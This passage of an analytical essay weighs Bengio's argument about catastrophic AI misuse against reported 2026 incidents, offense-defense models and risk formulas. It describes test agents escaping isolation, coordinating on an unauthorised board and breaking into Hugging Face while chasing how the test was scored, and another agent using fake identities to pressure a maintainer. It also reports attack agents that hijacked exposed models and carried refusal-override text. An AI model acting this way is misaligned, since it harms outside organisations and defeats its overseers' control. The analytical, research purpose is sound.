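An extortionist needs the key, the payment and some reputation for returning the data, so losing the key ruins the business. Someone who only wanted to destroy the databases wouldn't need the key, and JADEPUFFER's agent would have worked well for that person. At least when the damage is to data, then, victims are less protected by agents' unreliability against attackers who want to destroy than against criminals who want to get paid.

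Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* describes a second Sysdig report, from 20 July, in which JADEPUFFER soon returned to the first server with a program built to destroy trained AI models. The program targeted about 180 file types. The server was still there to attack and held planted text, which suggests it was a decoy, though Clark doesn't say so outright.

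All of this comes from one company that sells protection against such attacks. Brandefense, another security firm, noted in October that no government or independent authority had confirmed the incident. Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) accepts that the agent retried failed steps by itself but disputes that this is cause for alarm. None of the individual methods was new, as Clark also acknowledges, and the agent relied on weaknesses that had been publicly known for years.

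### How autonomous was the attack on Taiwan?

An attack on Taiwan's government that same month has better official confirmation. *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026), a CNN report published by Egypt Independent, gives the findings of the Israeli company Dream. Over four days, agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into 85 user accounts and took 2,500 personnel records. The campaign also extended to government suppliers and at least seven energy companies.

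According to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, the operator built the scaffold largely from Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, two free agents that ordinary users run for everyday tasks, and added software for making decisions. The scaffold could coordinate up to eight agents in each wave of the attack. This is the clearest real case of a harmful agent assembled from readily available software, though the added software shows that the operator had some skill.

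Dream said that agents had automated and coordinated much of the intrusion. Its strategy chief, Amir Becker, described an attacker that "strategizes, learns, and adjusts on its own" and looks for new techniques when blocked. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) calls the attack fully autonomous in its headline. But according to Ynet's *Taiwan confirms AI-driven attack after Israeli firm investigation* (2026), Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed only that the hackers had used a "hybrid approach" that combined manual work with help from agents such as OpenClaw.

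Dream and the ministry may partly be describing different things. Dream reconstructed the campaign from what it called the agents' "complete operational workspace", which would contain the agents' work. Someone who broke in by hand from another computer might leave no trace there. The ministry could examine the attacked systems, which would show both kinds of activity. The ministry agreed that agents had made the attack faster, cheaper and larger.

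Neither Dream nor the ministry has published enough to settle how much of the attack humans carried out. Dream refused to share its data with Reuters, and it gains customers if governments fear autonomous attackers. The ministry has an interest in appearing in control, and it stressed that the affected agencies had dealt with the incident. Its account of the human role is still safer to rely on, because it investigated the whole attack and had no obvious reason to invent manual work.

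The operator's identity is also uncertain. Security Affairs' *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* reports that internal messages connected to the tool were in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, while the stolen data was in the traditional script that Taiwan uses. This suggests that the operator is from the mainland, but it could be a state agency or a private group, and Taiwan's statement did not name China.

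Some of the targets sound more alarming than what happened to them. Reuters reports that the agents scanned Taiwan's nuclear safety agency for weaknesses. The agency is a regulator, and scanning its computers does not give an attacker control of a reactor. The known thefts were of passwords and personnel records, which are useful to spies.

### An agent that ran on hijacked models

In October 2026 the security company Symantec described an agent that looked for AI models other people had left exposed on the internet and used them to plan its attacks, so it didn't need an AI account of its own. The models' owners unknowingly paid for the computing. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) explains that using other people's models also keeps the agent's operators anonymous and out of reach of account bans.

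Symantec had set up a honeypot, a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI service. Over the summer, the agent's operators connected to it and sent their full instructions, expecting a working model to carry them out. The instructions allowed the agent to take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. It was to find vulnerable computers, steal passwords and databases, and install programs that use the victims' machines to earn cryptocurrency.

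The operators called one of its modes "Skynet", after the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. The mode was meant to find more computers and mine cryptocurrency on them. Unlike ChaosGPT, it had a goal that somebody might profit from.

Of all the cases, the Symantec capture is the best evidence of intent, because it includes the goal in the operators' own words, but it is the weakest evidence of results. Poireault (2026) notes in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* that the decoy didn't run any of the attacker's tools. The capture doesn't show how many real models the agent had hijacked or how many computers it had broken into, if any. The instructions also contained text meant to override a commercial model's refusals, but a decoy can't show whether that text would have worked on a real model.

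The 100,000 steps in this kind of crime are split among thousands of short attempts, so the operators don't have to trust the agent with one very long plan. An agent that made one fatal mistake in every thousand steps would have practically no chance of finishing a single plan of that length. But suppose each target takes 50 steps and one attempt in a thousand succeeds. The agent could then try 2,000 targets and would capture two of them on average, and the operators could ignore the failures.

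Unreliable agents are good enough for crimes like this, which helps explain why such crimes have come first. Someone planning a mass-casualty attack on one particular target would get far fewer chances. The difference would shrink if the attacker could try many targets without alerting anyone and didn't care which attack succeeded.

For Bengio's claim about access, hijacking an open-weight model on someone's private server is more troubling than stealing a Claude login, which leaves the provider's filters in place. On a private server, there may be no provider watching. The owner has also paid for the hardware, whose cost would otherwise have kept the attacker from running the model.

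### How common such agents are

None of the five cases shows how often attackers use agents, because companies publish the striking ones. Palisade Research, a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has tried to measure the rate with decoys. *Hunting for AI hackers* describes the group's network of servers that look real and poorly protected. To pick out language models among the attackers, Palisade checks whether a visitor follows instructions hidden in the server's text, which an ordinary attack program can't understand, and how quickly it responds.

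In a trial of about three months, reported in early 2025, the decoys in Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* recorded about 8.1 million hacking attempts and only eight possible AI agents, or about one per million attempts. By the beginning of June 2026, the total had reached 16,629,593 interactions. The early rate is too old to describe 2026, because models could do far less then, but it shows how much hacking happens without AI.

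The rate also depends on whether one counts attackers or attempts. A simple password-guessing program may make thousands of attempts in an afternoon, so agents were a larger share of attackers than of attempts. Attackers also have little reason to spend money on an agent to break into a server with an obvious password. They would save agents for harder targets, and those attacks would never reach Palisade's decoys.

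The evidence from Symantec's decoy has similar limits. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but most came from people or programs looking for usable models or trying stolen keys. That suggests considerable demand for access to other people's AI, but it doesn't show what the visitors wanted to do with it.

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned. Most of them, 560, had used Claude to prepare for attacks by developing malicious software. Only 54, or 6.5 percent, had used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network.

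Yet 80 percent of the accounts had misused Claude Code, which is itself an agent. Most of these people already had a capable agent and used it as a programmer. To carry out an autonomous attack, they would need to change what they ask for more than the tools they use. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose over the year (see the section on providers), and Guru and colleagues found the growth concentrated in the more dangerous kinds of work.

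These percentages can't be applied to attackers in general. The researchers selected accounts with enough detail to classify, out of the more than two million that Anthropic banned for all reasons in 2025. They also couldn't see attackers who use open-weight models. If the most careful attackers have moved to models that nobody monitors, Anthropic's sample would make attackers look less capable than they are.

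### Money and secrets

The operators in all these cases wanted money or information, and both aims depend on society continuing to function. None of them showed any sign of wanting mass death, so the record tests the intent route only for much more common motives.

People with worse motives could exist without appearing in the published cases. Suppose 60 people in the world wanted to kill everyone and 600,000 wanted to hack for profit, and each was equally likely to be behind a published case. The chance of finding any of the 60 among ten published cases would be about 0.1 percent, so the cases would look almost the same if those 60 people did not exist. A mass killing would be far more visible than another theft of passwords, so the absence of one does show that nobody has yet managed it with an agent.

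None of the cases described here involves an agent used by someone whose beliefs would justify killing everyone. The Palm Springs bomber held such beliefs, but he used AI to look up information. It is hard to say why nobody with such beliefs has managed to use an agent to cause harm. Willing people may have lacked access, been refused by a model, had agents that were too weak, or never tried.

An agent's ability to steal personnel records also doesn't show that it could kill large numbers of people. To do that, it would have to cause physical damage through a network or help make and release a weapon, and neither has happened in these cases. The extortion campaign came closest to endangering lives because its victims included healthcare providers and emergency services, where an interruption can delay treatment. That is serious, but on a much smaller scale than the harm Bengio had in mind.

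The cases establish that people with ordinary criminal and political motives can already get all the parts of a harmful agent and make them work together. Bengio's wrapper was a toy in 2023, but by 2026 spies and thieves had used similar arrangements, on both hosted models and free frameworks. People who want to do worse harm can start with the same parts, though they may need better ones.

### When nobody asked for an attack

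In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing company, in an intrusion that had no attacker in the usual sense. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a public benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, and they went beyond the task they were given. That task is to write working attack code for software with a known flaw, as onyxdigital explains in *When the defenders got locked out*.

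The 1,200 agents in the title of Information Age's *1,200 AI agents went rogue inside OpenAI* include some that did not join the attack. METR, which investigated the agents' behaviour, found in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

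OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, but only inside a test, and nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. The incident is therefore an example of the misalignment route, although an attacker might give agents a similar task. It is a useful comparison because the investigators knew who had built the agents and what their instructions were, whereas Sysdig and Dream knew less about the agents they investigated.

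Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 actions, nearly 30 times as many as Sysdig counted for JADEPUFFER. Most of the actions failed. Red Sky Alliance's *Four Disclosures, One Pattern* attributes the agents' success to persistence. The agents rebuilt broken tools, restored lost connections and returned to leads they had abandoned, until they could combine a series of unremarkable weaknesses to get in. They then operated in the company's live systems for about two and a half days.

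The agents kept working for four days without anyone having to stay angry, or even be angry in the first place. This bears on the argument that destructive people are rarely patient enough to carry out a complicated attack. A malicious operator with equally capable agents would still have needed to choose a target and pay for the computing, but could have let the software work through thousands of failures that would discourage a person.

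That operator would also have needed comparable access. A leading company was running its own agents in large numbers inside its testing programme, and an outside customer wouldn't normally have the same conditions or budget. The incident is better evidence about what an insider or someone who had stolen the weights could do than about what an ordinary account holder could.

Two further disclosures followed within weeks. In one of the British AI Security Institute's cyber tests, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the agent created false identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. Bengio had suggested in 2023 that an agent could manipulate people into helping it, and this one tried. However, pressing a volunteer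 to approve code is much easier than recruiting accomplices for a murder.

The news about Hugging Face also prompted Anthropic to look for similar behaviour by its own models. According to Securonix's *Episode II*, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test sessions and found intrusions into real organisations, two of which learned about them only when Anthropic contacted them. The agents in these cases weren't trying to harm the organisations, but some victims have probably also missed break-ins by agents that were, and nobody can count those cases.

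## Whether defenders with AI of their own would stop it

Hospitals, software companies and governments would also have capable agents, often better than a destructive actor's. Bengio's sixth step, the one most critics of the argument reject, is that the remaining defences fail anyway.

### Good AI against bad AI

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is the best-known critic of this kind. In January 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, an interviewer for TIME asked him what would happen if someone with an urge to dominate gave an AI that goal. LeCun replied, "it's my good AI against your bad AI", and said that smarter, good AIs would take down the bad ones, much as police and armies do. He wanted companies to release AI as widely as possible, so that progress would be fast and malicious users would always be behind.

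Early readers of Bengio's May 2023 post made a similar objection. They argued that a rogue AI might well overpower humanity as it was in 2023, but that by the time anybody can build one, people will have other AI systems of about the same ability to help them. The post doesn't explain why the malicious builder would be ahead of the defenders.

The strongest form of the reply rests on three advantages. Well-meaning people vastly outnumber those who want mass death. They own nearly all the computing power, so they can run far more agents. They also tend to have better models, since the models anyone can download are some months behind the best ones.

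The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open-source AI. LeCun answered that many Americans own very powerful weapons even though the police have a legal monopoly on force, and that guns endanger Americans far more than AI does. But a country can survive many failures by its police because each gunman kills a limited number of people, so the comparison is much less reassuring if a single failure could kill millions.

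LeCun has since left Meta but hasn't changed his mind. In a United Nations speech transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he called the dangers "very widely overstated" and compared restricting AI to restricting the printing press in the 15th century. He also said that language models can invent new things only in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the result. That exception covers a good deal of hacking, so his low opinion of language models is least reassuring about attacks on software.

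Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a different case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They think attempts to stop AI from spreading are hard to enforce and leave society dependent on a few guarded systems. They would rather build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, whoever has the technology. They would also put the main defences against misuse outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email doesn't have the information to distinguish marketing from phishing, but a mail filter can check the sender and the link.

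### How the weaker side could still win

Bengio worries most about a sudden jump, in which someone finds a better training method, applies it with the enormous amounts of data and computing power that companies already have, and gets a system far more intelligent than any other. He writes that the people in charge of this system would have "something like dynamite in their hands". Everyone else's AI would be too weak to help defend against it, however many copies they ran.

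Such a jump would defeat LeCun's reply, but the danger wouldn't come mainly from people who want to kill everyone. If the jump takes a leading company's computers, it will most likely happen at a leading company. A destructive actor would have to work there, steal the result or repeat it with much less hardware. A responsible group that made the jump could use its lead for defence, but it would have to do so before the method spread, and everyone else would have to trust it with that much power.

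Attackers could also win without a jump if destroying something takes less ability than protecting it. Open-weight models currently lag the best models by enough that defenders with the best models can finish tasks about two to four times as long as attackers can. That lead is enough if protecting a hospital's network takes twice as much work as breaking into it. But if breaking in takes a skilled person a week and securing the network takes a year, attackers will have a good enough model first. Defenders could divide the year's work among many agents, but only where the parts don't depend on one another.

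Defenders also have to be more careful than attackers. They test their agents and limit what the agents may do without approval, because a mistake such as deleting a hospital's records would cause the kind of harm they are trying to prevent. An attacker who wants to do damage can skip these precautions. Defenders also have to obey the law, which in most countries forbids breaking into a stranger's server even to repair it. If developers don't trust their newest models enough to release them, most defenders can't use them. Anthropic's pause on general releases has this effect, although the company can still share models with chosen partners.

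Defenders have to succeed every time. Someone who stops 99 attempts at mass murder has still failed if the hundredth works. Intruders face a similar problem once they get into a monitored network, because they must then avoid detection at every later step. But this helps defenders only if the attack takes many steps and somebody is watching the network.

Only some of these answers depend on how fast AI improves. The argument about a jump depends on it entirely, and Bengio accepts that society has a chance to adapt if AI improves slowly enough. Caution hurts defenders more when progress is fast, because a month of testing uses up more of their lead. With faster progress, a five-month head start leaves attackers with relatively worse models but gives defenders no more time to install anything. Defenders would need to succeed every time even if AI stopped improving.

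Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change partly because organisations take years to adopt new technology. If they are right about organisations, this delay puts defenders at a disadvantage. A hospital needs a budget, a supplier and trained staff before it can rely on a defensive agent, whereas a criminal can download an agent in an afternoon.

### What happens as both sides invest more

Cheap agents will let both attackers and defenders do far more work, and it isn't obvious who gains. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, models ground invasions and cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both cases, extra investment by both sides favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender once it is high enough.

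A simplified version of the software case shows why. Suppose a program has 10 hidden flaws, and attackers and defenders each have the same chance, *p*, of finding any one of them. Defenders fix what they find. Attackers can use a flaw only if they find it and the defenders miss it, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*). The chance that attackers have at least one usable flaw is then 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))^10. On a server whose owner never installs the fixes, the defenders' work makes no difference, and the chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10.

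| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker can break into a server with every fix | Attacker can break into a server with no fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 65% |
| 50% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 61% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 9% | Almost 100% |

At first, better tools help the attacker more, because each side finds flaws the other misses. Eventually the defenders find nearly every flaw the attacker does, but this protects only the people who install the fixes. Everyone else becomes steadily less safe as the tools improve.

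The model leaves out two important facts: programmers keep adding new flaws, so defenders have to keep searching, and the two sides don't search independently. People with similar tools tend to find similar flaws, which helps whoever searches first. The model also doesn't show where on the curve the world is now, which has to come from evidence.

Software also favours defenders because work on one program can protect every machine that runs it. Suppose defenders have 1,000 times an attacker's computing power but have to protect five million servers separately. Each server then gets one five-thousandth of what the attacker can use against it. If all the servers run the same program, however, the defenders can use all their computing power on that program and share the result. Their greater resources therefore help more with finding flaws in widely used software than with looking after each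 machine.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70 percent of websites use PHP, a free programming language. In October 2026 its developers fixed two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run programs on a website's server without logging in.

A developer had noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the security team considered several fixes, but each risked breaking other people's software or creating new problems. An attacker would not have had to worry about breaking other people's software. The team made decisions by consensus, and nobody had shown that the flaw could be used in an attack, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of PHP's developers, calls the delay a "structural failure".

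AI-assisted audits ended the delay. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP through an OpenAI programme, reported a working way to take over a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day, and Wiz reported further ways to exploit it on 24 August. Three teams finding one old flaw within two weeks suggests that people with similar tools find similar flaws, so an attacker with those tools could presumably have found it too.

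The fix came out on 21 October, 71 days after the first report. Four days earlier, Amazon's decoy servers had recorded an attempted attack, according to a company statement quoted by Tsai (2026) in *PHP2Shell*. Amazon couldn't tell how the attacker had learned of the flaw. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, suggests that skilled attackers either stole the details or found the flaw themselves.

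The people who knew the secret also made mistakes. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that Calif accidentally published a video of its attack working, which helped others develop their own versions. Early on 21 October, Chainguard, which had received the fix in advance, published software containing it before the agreed time. Attackers could then study the fix to work out the flaw while most users were still waiting for it. PHP's developers had already brought the release forward by a day.

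Many people expected mass break-ins, and governments and companies took hundreds of websites offline. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) describes mass activity soon after the release, but few of the attempts seem to have worked. By 29 October the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks, according to *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026). Dream, the company that investigated the attack on Taiwan, found a more serious campaign, apparently Chinese and AI-assisted, that had taken full control of 25 servers, some of them in an environment affiliated with the US government. The PHP flaw alone wasn't enough, so the attacker combined it with a flaw in Linux.

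*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did. The public evidence supports this, since the first known attempt came more than two months after the August reports. An attacker could still have used the flaw earlier without anyone noticing. The two months let the developers write a fix and get it to some of the largest hosting companies before most attackers knew what to look for.

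The good outcome was also partly due to luck. Whittaker thinks the secrecy mostly worked, but also that the flaws were hard to exploit. Tsai relays one explanation: attacks that succeeded on a quiet test machine tended to fail on a busy website, where other visitors' requests interfered. If the flaws had been easier to exploit, the same response could have led to a much worse outcome.

Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether defenders overreacted. The small number of break-ins can't settle this, because either a weak threat or a good response would produce that result. In late November, after the fix, another flaw reopened the same line of attack, according to Arghire (2026) in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*.

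### Getting the fixes installed

A hosting company with competent staff can react quickly. DreamHost had updated its entire network by the day after the PHP release. American federal agencies had until 29 October, eight days after the release, to update. Many smaller operators spent the first day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

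Many servers may never get the fix. Greig cites an analysis by VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files and addresses, which found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 used versions that PHP's developers no longer fix, while only 85,000 used the newest versions available before the emergency release. Running PHP doesn't prove that a server is open to attack, but Talos, Cisco's security research group, estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a fix.

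Slow patching is an old problem. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be using. Mass scanning for such flaws typically began within five days. AI can help attackers act sooner by turning a published fix into a working attack, as an open-weight model did with the Firefox browser in 2026. AI can also help owners find and update old machines, but somebody has to be responsible for each machine and willing to risk breaking whatever runs on it.

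Repair also depends on a few experts. Between 1 July and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that turned out to be wrong, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The team uses AI to check and group reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every fix. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the team as a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time. If AI finds flaws faster than such teams can fix them, the extra discoveries mostly add to the backlog, and attackers with the same tools can find the unfixed flaws too.

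The PHP episode supports both halves of Garfinkel and Dafoe's result. Defenders with good tools found a dangerous flaw first and protected a large part of the web. But the many unmaintained servers remained exposed, and their owners will face attackers with better agents each year.

### Germs and persuasion

A software patch costs almost nothing to copy, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to people. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020. Moderna designed its vaccine within days, but Britain didn't approve the first fully tested vaccine, made by Pfizer and BioNTech, until December. A brilliant AI could have shortened the design stage by a few days at most, so it would have needed to speed up trials and manufacturing to make much difference.

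An epidemic can spread very far in eleven months. If infections double every five days and nothing slows them, one case becomes about a million in 100 days, and after about 165 days there would be as many infections as people on Earth. Even a vaccine that took only 100 days would arrive late. Until a vaccine arrived, people would have to rely on early detection, isolation, masks and clean air. These work against many germs, so governments can prepare them before they know which one is coming.

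Defenders do have one advantage against biological attacks, which are harder to start than cyberattacks because the attacker needs materials and laboratory skill as well as a capable agent. Bengio suggests using AI to detect pathogens and making it harder to order synthetic biology products without registering as a trusted person. Once a biological attack has started, though, it is harder to stop than a cyberattack. Having more computing power than the attacker helps much less than it does with software, because defenders also need hospital beds and vaccine factories, which computing power can't supply.

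Manipulation exploits human judgement, which can't be improved quickly. LeCun cites Facebook's moderation as proof that AI can defend people against harmful messages. In *Yann LeCun*, a 2023 TIME interview, he says that Facebook's systems automatically caught about 25 percent of hate speech five years earlier and 95 percent the previous year. Meta's published rate of this kind counts only posts that the company removed, so it doesn't show how much hate speech stayed up. TIME notes that the effectiveness of these systems has drawn intense criticism.

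Unlike most targets of manipulation, Facebook also has the advantage of controlling where the messages appear. Nobody can filter a phone call or a private offer of paid work in the same way. Manipulation seldom kills many people directly, so it matters here mainly because an agent could use it to recruit helpers or set two countries against each other.

The claim that good AI will beat bad AI is most plausible for well-maintained software and much weaker for a contagious disease, where a better model can't make up for slow factories. An attacker would presumably choose the field where defenders are slowest, if they had the skill to exploit it. Bengio thinks AI could improve defences in several of these fields but does not consider it a "silver bullet". He wants to reduce the danger in every way possible, including by limiting who can use the most capable systems.

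### Adapting to AI that has already spread

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues ask what society can do once an AI capability has spread. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability that has spread to a given extent. Controlling development gets harder as more companies build advanced AI, and it blocks good uses along with bad ones, so they want adaptation alongside such controls. Their framework has three kinds of measure.

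- Avoidance makes people less likely to use AI harmfully in the first place. Bengio's proposal to punish the counterfeiting of human identities as severely as the counterfeiting of money is an example.
- Defence keeps a harmful use from causing damage. An attacker may try the PHP flaws on a server, for instance, and fail because the owner has installed the fix.
- Remedy limits the damage once it has begun. A company whose databases an agent has deleted can restore them from a copy kept offline.

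Avoidance is the least promising response to someone who wants everyone dead, because the threat of prison means little to a person who expects to die. Defence matters more. Remedy can't help after an extinction, but it can keep a bad attack from becoming far worse. If an agent shut down a country's electricity, for example, many of the deaths would come later, as hospitals and water supplies failed. The number of deaths would depend largely on how quickly engineers could restart the grid by hand.

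Adaptation also takes time. People have to identify a danger, choose a response and put it in place, then start again when AI improves. The PHP fix took about ten weeks from the first alarming report, less time than open-weight models usually take to match the best closed ones. Installing it everywhere will take far longer, and rebuilding a hospital's computer systems or adding vaccine factories takes years. Governments would have to begin such slow measures before anyone has shown that the danger is real.

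LeCun is right that well-meaning people have far more resources than people who want to cause mass harm, but those resources help only when somebody spends them on defence. Large technology companies depend on the programming language PHP, for example, yet Whittaker reports that they don't contribute their share of its upkeep, and that bug reports are rising while the number of contributors stays about the same.

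## Estimating the risk and choosing what to do about it

Governments have to decide how to respond to this danger before anyone knows how likely a catastrophe is. They get little help from a single overall probability and more from an estimate that breaks the risk into parts, because each measure they could take changes only some of those parts.

### Bengio's poll of June 2023

Bengio opened his FAQ by asking AI and policy experts to estimate the probability that each of four statements is true, assuming that society makes no relevant changes to its rules.

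- A: Within 10 years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI system at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: If A is true, someone will intentionally instruct such a system to do something that would be catastrophic if it succeeded.
- C: If A is true, someone will instruct such a system in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example by giving it a strong goal of preserving itself.
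- D: If A is true and B or C happens, existing defences will protect people from catastrophe.

He calls the four probabilities PA, PB, PC and PD, and combines them as follows:

Risk = PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

The middle part is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. The chance that nobody gives the system a catastrophic goal is 1 − PB, and the chance that nobody makes it dangerously misaligned is 1 − PC. Multiplying these gives the chance that neither happens, and the middle part is 1 minus that product. The last part, 1 − PD, is the chance that the defences fail.

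Of the argument's six steps, PA covers whether very capable AI exists, and PB combines whether anyone wants to misuse it with whether such people can get hold of it. The formula has no term for how hard it is to build the agent or for whether the agent accepts the goal.

Bengio mentions later in the FAQ that AI researchers he consulted had answered the poll, but he doesn't give figures for their answers. That summer, ABC News' *AI's dark in-joke* (2023) reported his own estimate of about a 20 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome. He gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within a decade, a more than 50 percent chance that AI or people would turn the technology against humanity on a large scale, and "maybe 50 per cent" that people could hold off such attacks. These estimates don't exactly match the poll's statements, which concern superhuman AI, a higher bar than human-level AI. For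 the total to be 20 percent, the second of the three chances would have to be about 80 percent, because 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. If it were exactly 50 percent, the total would be 12.5 percent.

This example uses values chosen only for illustration: PA = 0.5, PB = 0.9, PC = 0.5 and PD = 0.8. The chance that at least one of B and C happens is 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, so the risk is 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.095, or 9.5 percent.

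| Change to the example | Risk |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5% |
| Nobody creates a misaligned system (PC = 0) | 9% |
| Nobody misuses the system on purpose (PB = 0) | 5% |
| Defences hold 90% of the time instead of 80% | 4.75% |

Solving misalignment barely lowers the risk here, because someone would very probably cause a catastrophe on purpose if nobody caused one by mistake. This is the strongest numerical case for taking the intent route seriously, but it depends on setting PB at 0.9. If PB is 0.1 and the other values stay the same, the risk is 5.5 percent. Solving misalignment then lowers it to 1 percent, while ending malicious use lowers it only to 5 percent. The formula therefore shows that closing one route leaves the other open, but not which route is more dangerous.

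The benefit of a measure also depends on what else people have done. In the first example, solving misalignment reduces the risk by half a percentage point if malicious use continues and by five points if it has ended. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, points out that if humans already had a 99 percent chance of ending civilisation within 20 years, a murderous superintelligence could add at most one percentage point. He concludes that worries about superintelligence are at most secondary. His arithmetic is right, but he treats the human risk as fixed. If people cut that risk to 10 percent, a superintelligence could add up to 90 points.

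Anyone answering the poll in 2026 would probably choose a higher PA than in 2023, given what agents can now do. But even if A were certain, the risk in the example would only double, to 19 percent. People could disagree much more about PB and PD.

### How access changes the chance of an attempt

PB is hard to guess directly, but it can be built up from two simpler quantities. Let *N* be the number of people with access to a sufficiently capable system and *q* the chance that any one of them tries to cause a catastrophe with it. One person refrains with probability 1 − *q*. If people decide independently, all of them refrain with probability (1 − *q*)^*N*, so

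PB = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

When *q* is small, PB depends almost entirely on *Nq*, the average number of people who would try. A million people who each have a one-in-a-million chance of trying give about the same PB as a thousand people who each have a one-in-a-thousand chance.

Bengio says that cutting access by a factor of 1,000 would cut the risk by almost as much. This holds for PB only if few people would try in the first place.

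| Average number who would try (*Nq*) | PB with full access | PB with a thousandth of the access |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 1 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

In the second row, cutting access divides PB by more than 600. In the third, it divides PB by only about ten, because removing 99.9 percent of the attempts still leaves one chance in ten that somebody tries. In the last row, cutting access barely changes the chance that anyone tries, though it greatly reduces the number of attempts.

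Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar assumption about engineered pandemics in their 2023 overview. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people can create new pathogens, and write that the chance of such a pandemic is proportional to the number of people with the skills and access. Proportionality is a good approximation while the chance is small. If 30,000 people produced a 1 percent chance, 300,000 would produce a chance of about 9.6 percent. But 30 million would make a pandemic practically certain, so adding more people could hardly raise the chance.

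Statement B also has no deadline. A respondent who imagines the first year after superhuman AI arrives may reasonably give a much lower PB than one who imagines the next fifty. Sotos avoids this problem by using a probability per year. In his example, 3,000 molecular biologists know how to collapse civilisation, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year. Civilisation then has an even chance of lasting 231 years, or 23 years if there are 30,000 such biologists. Over a decade, the chance of collapse is about 3 percent with 3,000 biologists and 26 percent with 30,000. He chose these inputs for illustration. The model comes from *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), which uses it to estimate how long civilisations stay able to communicate across space.

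### Defences that have to work many times

PD has a similar problem, because it depends on the number of attempts. If a defence stops 99 percent of attempts, PD is 0.99 for a single attempt. If a hundred people each try once, independently, the chance of stopping all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of stopping all hundred, the defence would have to stop about 99.9 percent of attempts.

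Real attempts aren't independent. Defenders may repair a weakness after the first attack, which makes later ones less likely to succeed. But a successful method may spread among attackers. If every attacker relies on the same method and it doesn't work, a hundred attempts are no more dangerous than one.

A better estimate uses the expected number of successful attempts, *Nqs*, where *Nq* is the expected number of attempts and *s* is the probability that each one succeeds. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 1 − e^(−*Nqs*). With 100 expected attempts and a 1 percent chance of success for each, *Nqs* is 1 and the chance of catastrophe is about 63 percent. If access were reduced to a thousandth of that level, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 0.1 percent.

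This partly supports Bengio's remark. PB falls only about tenfold in this case, but the chance of a catastrophe falls more than 600-fold, because most attempts fail and the risk depends on how many are made. His formula leaves this out because it applies PD once, however many people try. With PD = 0.99, and ignoring misalignment, it would put the risk at only 1 percent before the restriction and 0.1 percent after it. It understates both the original risk and the value of limiting access.

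### Mistakes that can change the answer

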